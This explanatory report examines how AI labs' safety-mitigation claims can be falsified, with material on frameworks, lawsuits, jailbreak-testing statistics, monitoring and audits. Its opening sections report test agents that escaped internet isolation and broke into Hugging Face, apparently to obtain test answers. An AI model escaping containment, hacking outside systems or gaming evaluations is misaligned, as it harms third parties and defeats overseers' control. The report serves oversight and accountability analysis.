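### "Pacing" after the Hugging Face break-in, August 2026

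A more serious incident followed five months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

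The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked whether the models had reached the framework's Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading they had, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. He also asked where the misalignment safeguards were, now that a model had clearly acted alone for a long time. OpenAI did not answer the question about the threshold but promised a technical report.

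On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. It also said it had assessed Sol as High. The post gave no rating for the unreleased model that had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI published a fuller announcement on 18 August. The company wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" and was relying on three safeguards: monitoring to detect worrying behaviour so that staff could respond, alignment work to make harmful actions less likely, and security measures to limit what a model could reach. This is clearer than most announcements because OpenAI gave the purpose of each safeguard separately. These purposes roughly match three of the meanings of "mitigated", which are watching for harm, making it less likely and making it less severe.

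OpenAI also aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff would then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. If both steps went to plan, the agents could continue for at most an hour after detection, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours in all.

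But the deadlines start only when the system detects something. OpenAI acknowledged that before the change it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. Readers could check the promised speed against a future incident, but they could not estimate how many incidents the new system would miss, because OpenAI did not publish a detection rate for it.

The framework had promised something simpler for a model at the Critical level.

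| | The rule of April 2025 | What OpenAI did in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches the Critical threshold | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra has reached it |
| Action | "Halt further development" | Pause Astra work that does not meet the new security requirements, pause one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and hold back the largest planned run |
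| Condition for resuming | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | For Astra, each piece of work meets the stricter requirements |

OpenAI went further than the rule by acting before it was certain and by requiring the new controls to be in place for the work it resumed. The rule requires OpenAI only to specify the controls. But OpenAI did not halt all development, since some training and testing of Astra continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" work on the model as its framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt".

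Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on when it specified its safeguards. Its 7 August announcement, made the morning after it reached its conclusion about Astra, listed stricter security controls. If that list counted as specifying the safeguards, the required halt could have lasted less than a day. If the rule required a full written standard, OpenAI was still working on one, since it wrote on 18 August that it had been defining the requirements over the preceding weeks. The framework cites an appendix for the High standard but nothing for a Critical one, so an outsider cannot tell which interpretation is right.

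OpenAI presented the pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development". Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though in its post it named the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

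The decision on Astra came quickly. OpenAI released it as a Critical-level model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

### California's lawsuit, November 2026

OpenAI acknowledged in a report of 26 August 2026 that its experimental models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over what the company knew beforehand and what it told the public.

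The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

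The state accepts that OpenAI "attempts to mitigate these risks" in the models it releases, but alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes the same protections during experiments and training. Developers have a legitimate reason to do this when they measure a model's abilities, but the test environment then has to contain the model without those protections.

According to California, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If both counts use the same definition, it had disclosed at most about a third of them. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

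OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It objected that California had singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A few days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued five developers: OpenAI and companies belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic allegedly acted without authorisation. A coalition of 15 states has separately demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

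California sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so what OpenAI said about its safeguards matters to that claim. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, and a company can create one without misleading anybody, so OpenAI could win on one claim and lose on the other.

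In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. In its view, then, OpenAI had shifted part of the risk to people who had not agreed to it.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. But a court might count violations differently and reach a far larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to repay improperly obtained money and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. An order to abate the nuisance might affect OpenAI more, because a judge would probably have to decide what the company must do to keep its models contained.

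## Whether a mitigation claim can be shown false

California's case against OpenAI rests partly on what the company said about its safeguards. A court can find such statements false only if they are falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to be false. Claims about mitigation differ greatly in how falsifiable they are.

| Claim | Example | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
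| A safeguard exists | A filter checks every conversation | One conversation that the filter did not check |
| It performs at a stated rate | At most 0.25% of attacks succeed | A large enough test in which clearly more succeed |
| The residual risk is below a stated level | The chance of a disaster is below 0.1% a year | Evidence that an estimate behind the figure is wrong or, less conclusively, a disaster |
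| The residual risk is acceptable | The model is safe enough to release | Nothing, unless the company has said what it would not accept |

Companies mostly publish evidence that a safeguard exists or did well in a test, but the public mostly wants to know whether the remaining risk is small. "We have mitigated the risk" can mean any of the four claims, so a company that is challenged can say it meant whichever one it can prove.

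### Filters that were off for eleven months

To check whether a safeguard exists, one has to know where it is supposed to run. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections of May 2025 included classifiers that block help with biological weapons. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers had not run on its human-feedback traffic, in which contractors talk to the models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) put the number of unfiltered exchanges at 133 million, or about 400,000 a day.

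The original announcement described protections for the released product, so the disclosure does not clearly contradict it. The claim that Anthropic uses classifiers was true throughout, but a claim that classifiers check all use of the model would have been false from the start, and a single unfiltered exchange would have refuted it.

Only someone with access to Anthropic's logs could have found the gap by comparing the number of exchanges with the number of classifier checks. Anthropic had apparently not noticed the gap when it published its risk assessment in February 2026, and it has since revised that assessment to be less favorable. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, so the added risk may have been small.

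### How many clean tests a failure rate needs

The invented company's filter is supposed to cut the success rate of misuse attempts from 1% to 0.25%. Suppose testers make *n* independent attacks and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. To bring the bound down to 0.25%, the company needs about 3 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,200 attacks with no successes. It gets only 200 real misuse attempts a year, so collecting that many without testing would take six years.

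A filter that only just meets the claim will nearly always fail this test. If exactly 0.25% of attacks get through, three out of 1,200 will succeed on average, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. To have an 80% chance of passing, the filter would have to let through no more than about one attack in 5,400. A larger test can allow for a few successful attacks.

| Successful attacks in the test | Total attacks needed to support a rate below 0.25% |
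|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 4,200 |

The company should also decide beforehand which result would count against the claim. If the true rate were 0.25%, seven or more successes in 1,200 attacks would happen only about 3% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to reject the claim. One to six successes would be inconclusive.

None of the 183 people who attacked Anthropic's prototype classifiers found a universal jailbreak. By the same arithmetic, the upper bound on the share of such people who could find one is 3/183, or 1.6%. In the later public test, one of 339 participants, or 0.3%, found one. The classifiers and participants were different, but the later rate was below the first test's upper bound, which makes the result less surprising.

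### Attackers who learn

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the attacks are independent. A company can break this assumption without noticing, for example by generating 1,200 prompts from 12 templates. If the filter treats all versions of a template alike, the test contains only 12 independent trials. If no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is then 22% instead of 0.25%.

Real attackers also drop what failed, build on what nearly worked and share what succeeded. Their success rate rises as they learn, and it may be close to 100% for anyone who copies a reliable published method. A bound calculated from last month's attacks therefore applies only to those attacks.

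A claim about such people needs a different unit, such as the hours that a team of stated skill needs to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's testers found one universal jailbreak every 229 hours in the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex, while the UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours. The claim "Breaking this monitor takes 100 hours of expert work" would therefore have been true only for OpenAI's testers.

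Anthropic has tried to keep up with attackers by automating the search for jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to find them at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The company was only moderately confident of succeeding. In October it declared the goal complete, after comparing its automated system with bug bounties it had run between April and September.

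Outsiders can hold Anthropic to this goal more easily than to most, because Anthropic set the comparison and the date in advance and could have failed in public. But the test was whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties, and Anthropic planned to decide this in its own report. A count of jailbreaks by severity, with weights chosen in February, would have left less room for judgment.

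### A year without a disaster

A company may argue that its safeguards work because no disaster has happened since it installed them. The strength of this evidence depends on how often disasters would have happened without them. If disasters occur independently at an average of λ a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ). In both columns of the table, working safeguards prevent three-quarters of disasters.

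| | Frequent misuse | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events a year if the safeguards do nothing | 2 | 0.01 |
| Expected events a year if they work | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Chance of a quiet year if they do nothing | 0.14 | 0.990 |
| Chance of a quiet year if they work | 0.61 | 0.998 |
| How much likelier a quiet year is if they work | 4.5 times | 1.01 times |
| Confidence that they work after one quiet year, starting from 50% | 82% | 50.2% |

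A year without incidents is moderately good evidence that safeguards work against misuse that would otherwise be frequent, but almost no evidence that they work against a rare disaster. It would take about 200 years without such a disaster to provide equally strong evidence.

A disaster would be more informative, because one is about four times as likely in a given year if the safeguards do nothing than if they work as claimed. Even so, it would not prove the company wrong, since a once-in-400-years event can happen in the first year. The claim is also of little use to the people it is supposed to reassure if only a disaster can provide strong evidence against it.

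An auditor therefore has to test a claim of low residual risk by checking the estimates behind it, such as the number of attackers, their chance of getting past the filter and the time staff need to respond. Some of these estimates concern frequent events, so evidence about them accumulates quickly. If one of the estimates is badly wrong, the company no longer has grounds for its claim, although the true risk might still be low for some other reason.

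### Whether "acceptable" can be false

The claim that "the remaining risk is acceptable" is at least partly a value judgment, so it may seem that it cannot be false. Two people can agree that a model creates a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths, and agree about its benefits, but still disagree about whether to release it, and no further test would settle their disagreement.

This is true of the choice of a limit, but much less true of whether a company has kept to a limit it has published. Suppose a company writes in January that it will accept a yearly chance of disaster of up to 1 in 1,000, and in June it releases a model for which its own estimate is 1 in 300. The risk is unacceptable by the company's own rule, and readers can see this even if they would accept 1 in 300 themselves.

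A company has to set the threshold before it sees the result, because afterwards it can always choose one it has met. For example, GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% on forbidden cyber requests would have met a threshold of 90% but not one of 95%.

Fixing the limit early solves only part of the problem. Nobody can observe a probability of 1 in 1,000, so checking whether a risk is below such a limit depends on how well the company's estimate can be checked. A pass mark on a test is much easier to check, but it may be a poor guide to the risk, as with Meta's example that allows unsafe answers to 60% of requests under attack. A company could publish both the limit and the pass mark, and explain why it thinks a model that passes the test also stays below the limit.

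Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic defined one of its thresholds for automated AI research as compressing two years of past AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) chose the first meaning in April. In the current policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, so normal progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold and progress at double the rate is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

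That is precise enough for an outsider to dispute. But the threshold also requires that automation "plausibly" accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, which is a matter of judgment. Anthropic had already conceded that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, gives the fullest evidence on how precise companies are. The researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process, with each area counting for a quarter of the total. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, and 100% means it could hardly do better.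 Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

| Company | Overall score | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
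| Magic | 11% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% |

Risk treatment covers what a company will do about a risk and how it will check that its measures keep working. The highest score for any type of safeguard was Amazon's 74% for security measures, which it earned partly by naming the encryption standards it uses. No company scored above 40% for safeguards against misuse. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

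In the part on risk analysis, no company scored above 10% for stating a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without such a standard, a failed safeguard test cannot show that a company has broken its framework.

The scores measure what companies have written, so a low score does not mean that a company's safeguards are weak. The researchers checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, so a company could gain points by publishing a pass mark that almost any model would meet. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some of the documents have changed since the study, which used Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and predates Meta's illustrative pass marks.

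### Demands for probabilities and the case for flexible wording

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks dated December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities before and after mitigation. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the views are their own.

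Collman and colleagues also argued that Google left out a qualification when it wrote about models that "pose risks of severe harm", since it could only know which models it had *assessed* to pose them. The difference matters if a test misses a dangerous ability, because safeguards that depend on a positive test will then never come into force. They wanted companies to estimate how often tests miss such abilities. Similarly, they thought a company could reasonably leave out a danger such as extreme persuasion if it showed that the risk was below some percentage, but not because it did not understand the danger.

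Some proponents of publishing risk estimates expect critics to dispute any number a company publishes, but say this is "to some extent, the whole point", because an explicit estimate gives critics something to correct. They cite NASA, which often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

All five frameworks have since been replaced, but much of the criticism still applies. OpenAI now says it estimates the probability of harm for three of its four risk categories, but its framework does not include the estimates. Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", although their headline ratings are phrases such as "very low".

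The case for demanding numbers is weakest for dangers that nobody has thought of. If one company puts the probability of such a danger at 2% and another at 5%, no observation is likely to show which is right. Numbers are far more useful for events that happen often. For example, a company could state before each release that there is a 10% chance of outsiders finding a universal jailbreak within three months. If its forecasts were accurate, this should happen to about two of 20 releases, and if it happened to ten, the forecasts would be discredited. Collman and colleagues also believe that honest estimates would show the risk to be unacceptably high, but someone who doubts this could still want the estimates.

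The best argument for flexible wording is Anthropic's experience with precise rules. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had broken the letter of the policy several times. One round of tests was three days past its three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months. Another rule required a safety margin for a sixfold increase in a model's scale, but Anthropic's methods could not confidently predict the effects of such an increase. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track compliance.

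A company can break a precise rule without putting anyone in danger, and such a rule can require something nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic still says that it cannot specify in much detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. It admits that this is a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

But the same review found that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which probably mattered more than a three-day delay. Clear requirements make such failures easier to find and report. A company can also keep its flexibility by changing a rule openly and giving its reasons, as Anthropic did with the deadline.

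The Frontier Model Forum has a different worry, cited by the SaferAI researchers, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is an argument for letting companies change their thresholds, but not for keeping them vague, since a company could publish an exact figure and state when it would relax it.

### Promises to look again

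A few commitments come close to stating what would refute a company's judgment. For example, OpenAI has promised to record the conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. If it published those conditions, anyone who saw one occur could ask why the model was still available.

For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also promises to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident. Every six months, it will consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe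 or safer under the Code of Practice.

The exemption for unchanged abilities does not account for safeguards that stop working. A new jailbreak can make a model's filter useless even if the model has not changed. OpenAI might still treat a new jailbreak as grounds for an update under the general rule, but its examples do not include one.

Google uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Version 2.0 of its framework said that Google "will" update a safety case through adversarial testing and revised threat models, and listed evidence that monitoring should draw on, including incidents of misuse and the results of continued testing. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". If new test results came out and the safety case stayed the same, an outsider who knew of them could have accused Google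 of breaking its promise under the older wording, but would have no basis for that complaint under the newer one.

Version 3.0 also dropped a figure from the threshold for AI research, which had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. It now refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". The SaferAI researchers found no clear justification for these changes, though they note that Google's internal practice may not have changed.

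Anthropic made the most direct commitment of this kind in its May 2025 policy, which required it to specify in advance the evidence that would show an ASL-3 system was operating "within the accepted risk range". Evidence outside that range would have counted against the system. The current policy relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic discusses how effective its mitigations are after putting them in place.

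### Anthropic's Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each type of threat after its mitigations. It must also keep its practices in line with the report or disclose noteworthy departures, even temporary ones. The eleven-month gap in the classifiers is the sort of departure this rule should reveal.

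Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misaligned models into eight main claims and lists four limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This use of "mitigated" is unusually candid because it describes something that may or may not happen, whereas companies more often write about mitigation in the past tense.

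Critics can dispute each claim separately, but they have to guess what probabilities the words stand for. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% gets a 2% chance (5% × 40%) that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail to mitigate it. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% gets 0.4%.

The ratings do respond to evidence. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four threats moved up. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and it revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse because of the classifier gap. It kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models now do too well on the best tests for the results to show much. According to Webull, Anthropic said its arguments would probably still support "very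 low" for misalignment, but it chose the higher rating because of uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. That choice was cautious, but it means the rating does not follow from the published arguments alone, so a critic who refuted one of them could not tell whether the rating should change.

METR has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

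METR was more critical of the first full Risk Report, from February 2026, which rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Anthropic had apparently changed the rating to "low" before August, since the commentary describes the rating as staying at that level.

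In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The threshold gave METR something definite to dispute. Their agreement that the risk was "low" is harder to interpret, because METR and Anthropic could have quite different probabilities in mind.

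How useful a review is also depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, when a company has a veto, the public cannot know whether it has blocked other reviews. For the November review, METR saw extensive internal data and was free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

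In its policy, Anthropic promises reviewers better terms for a full external review. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. But Anthropic must commission such a review only if a report both covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and is redacted so heavily that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report and thought it should next time.

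The reviews also arrive late. METR published its findings on automated research almost four months after 15 July, the date Anthropic's assessment applied to. If METR had found that Anthropic underestimated the risk, that could have corrected the record and influenced later decisions, but the models would already have been in use for months.

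## A shared vocabulary that an auditor could use

Chemical engineers, designers of electronic safety systems and American drug regulators have made claims about reduced risk for decades, and some of their methods for checking those claims would also work for AI.

### When a protection layer earns credit

Chemical engineers estimate the frequency of an accident by starting with the event that could cause it and then counting the layers of protection that could stop it. A layer earns credit only if it meets four conditions:

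- **Specific:** it can stop or limit the particular accident under study.
- **Independent:** it still works when the initial fault has occurred and other layers have failed.
- **Dependable:** it has a known and sufficiently low chance of failing when needed.
- **Auditable:** inspectors can test it and examine its records.

Suppose the controller that fills a tank fails once every ten years. An operator who hears an alarm fails to act one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in 100. The expected rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year, or one in 10,000 years. If the alarm uses the same level sensor as the controller, one broken sensor can disable both. The analyst then leaves the alarm out of the calculation, and the estimate becomes one overflow in 1,000 years.

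Many AI safeguards would lose credit under these rules. A filter built from the model it guards may share that model's weaknesses, so the filter and the model's refusal training might count as only one layer. The invented company's unread monitoring records would receive no credit, and neither would a usage policy that attackers can ignore.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, ties risk reduction to a failure probability. If a safety function fails one in every 100 times it is needed, its risk reduction factor is 100.

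| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The invented company's filter cuts successful attacks from 1% to 0.25%, a factor of four, which is too little for level 1. Anthropic's classifiers cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test, a factor of about 20. That is numerically within the range for level 1, but the comparison is limited because the figures in the table are for functions that a plant needs at most about once a year, while a popular model's filter may face attacks every day.

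The failure probability also depends on how often somebody tests the equipment. Suppose a valve breaks once in 50 years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. With yearly tests, a break goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the valve is out of action about 1% of the time. With a test every five years, the figure is about 5%. The same reasoning applies well to AI. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers lasted eleven months, but a weekly check that covered contractors' conversations would have exposed it within about a week.

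Failure probabilities are hard to apply to AI safeguards. Valves wear out more or less at random, and engineers can learn their failure rates from thousands of similar valves. An AI filter may be only months old, and attackers search for its weaknesses. IEC 61508 does not assign failure probabilities to software faults either, because a faulty program fails every time the same conditions occur. Instead, it requires stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels. A jailbreak resembles a software fault, except that the attacker can create the conditions on purpose.

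### Checking whether a drug safety programme works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for a drug with serious risks. For example, the acne drug isotretinoin can cause severe birth defects, so patients who could become pregnant have to take pregnancy tests before they receive it. The manufacturer of a new drug must assess whether the strategy is meeting its goals at least three times, at 18 months, three years and seven years after the FDA approves the strategy.

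The FDA can therefore ask both whether fewer pregnancies are exposed to the drug and whether pharmacies follow the rules. AI companies mostly report on the equivalent of the second, such as whether a filter is running. The FDA's timetable would be too slow for AI, since a company may replace a model within months. Unlike a drug's side effects, attackers also adapt to the measures meant to stop them.

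Required assessments may also fail to show whether a programme works. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 49 of these programmes and reported that the FDA had found only seven that met all their goals. Nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments lacked information the FDA had requested, and the agency had no reliable way to measure the programmes' effectiveness. Still, the requirement made it easier to discover how little anyone knew about whether the programmes worked.

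### The MIT list of 831 mitigations

AI companies and standards bodies don't yet have common names for their safeguards. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led project, proposes some. It defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", which excludes insurance.

The researchers extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including proposed laws, government guidance and academic reports. They tried using language models, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed mitigations, so people did the final extraction and sorting. After trying several ways of grouping the items, they combined the stages of a system's life with a distinction between technical measures and human behaviour. Three rounds of revision produced four categories with 23 subcategories. Sixteen items, such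 as "avoiding hype", did not fit any category.

The examples in the table come from Ready Research's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, a draft of the same scheme.

| Category | Mitigations | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk committees, power to veto a release |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Input and output filters, removal of hazardous knowledge |
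| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Outside audits, identity checks, emergency shutdown |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Model cards, incident reports |

The shares are weak evidence of which safeguards matter or how often companies use them. Two documents, from NIST and the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 items, so their long lists strongly affect the totals.

The list is also broader than its definition suggests. Its largest subcategory, testing and auditing, has 127 items, but a test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. A company could adopt measures from all four categories without making an attack less likely. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy has no effectiveness ratings and that many mitigations are listed without the risk they address.

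An auditor could still use the list to divide a large review into parts and to check whether two companies mean the same thing by "red teaming", a term that covers many different tests. The taxonomy is preliminary, and the leading companies' safety frameworks still use their own categories.

### Nine open problems from Oxford

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), published two months later, defines "mitigation" more narrowly as measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, and explicitly excludes transferring or accepting a risk. It treats monitoring mainly as a way to detect problems and call for help, and notes that documentation does not reduce risk directly.

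That definition would settle many disputes about the word, but an auditor could not use it to determine whether a particular safeguard works. The paper lists nine unsolved problems with mitigation.

| Where the safeguard acts | What researchers and companies still have to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | How to make data filtering a reliable safeguard |
| Model | How to evaluate complex behaviour and harms that build up, how to make the removal of knowledge last, and what to conclude from incomplete robustness tests |
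| System | How to keep monitoring accurate, how to steer a model reliably, and how to keep guardrails suited to changing risks |
| Wider ecosystem | How to make documentation reduce risk, and how to link incident reports to corrective action |

Early evidence suggests that data filtering can remove complex scientific knowledge more robustly than it can remove simple tendencies such as toxicity. Unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, works in most situations, but attackers can often bring the knowledge back. Before approving a model on the basis of unlearning, an auditor would need to know which attacks the company had tried and when.

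Harm can also build up over many conversations. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of chats in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. A test that grades single answers could miss such a pattern.

The paper classifies five of the nine problems as conflicts with established risk management and two as gaps in scientific consensus. The other two, on documentation and incident reports, are failures to apply what experts already agree on. The paper names who should work on each problem but deliberately proposes no solutions, so it gives companies a definition they can adopt but not yet a method.

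### Safety cases and four levels of audit

Safety cases would standardise the form of a company's argument, but two companies could still mean different things by "mitigated". Google and Anthropic have used safety cases for some risks. METR's example framework goes further and requires a safety case, approved by both a governance board and an outside organisation, for a model that can greatly accelerate AI research.

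Safety cases work best for mature technology, and they cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case loses value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and may then create a false sense of safety.

An auditor must also say how thoroughly they checked the argument. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The costs are their rough estimates.

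| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with access to the model and a few internal documents | Tests found no evidence that the model can reliably assist new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between the documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rule | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
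| 3 | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | The company has had no secret training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with checks on hardware and surprise inspections | The company is complying, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor's chance of finding the gap in Anthropic's classifiers would have depended heavily on the level of the audit. A level 1 auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements, and Anthropic apparently did not know about the gap. A level 2 auditor would probably have had to sample the contractors' traffic to find it. A level 3 auditor can inspect everything the company does, and so would have had a much better chance.

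Brundage and colleagues call the general problem an "abstraction error", meaning that an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a company may protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

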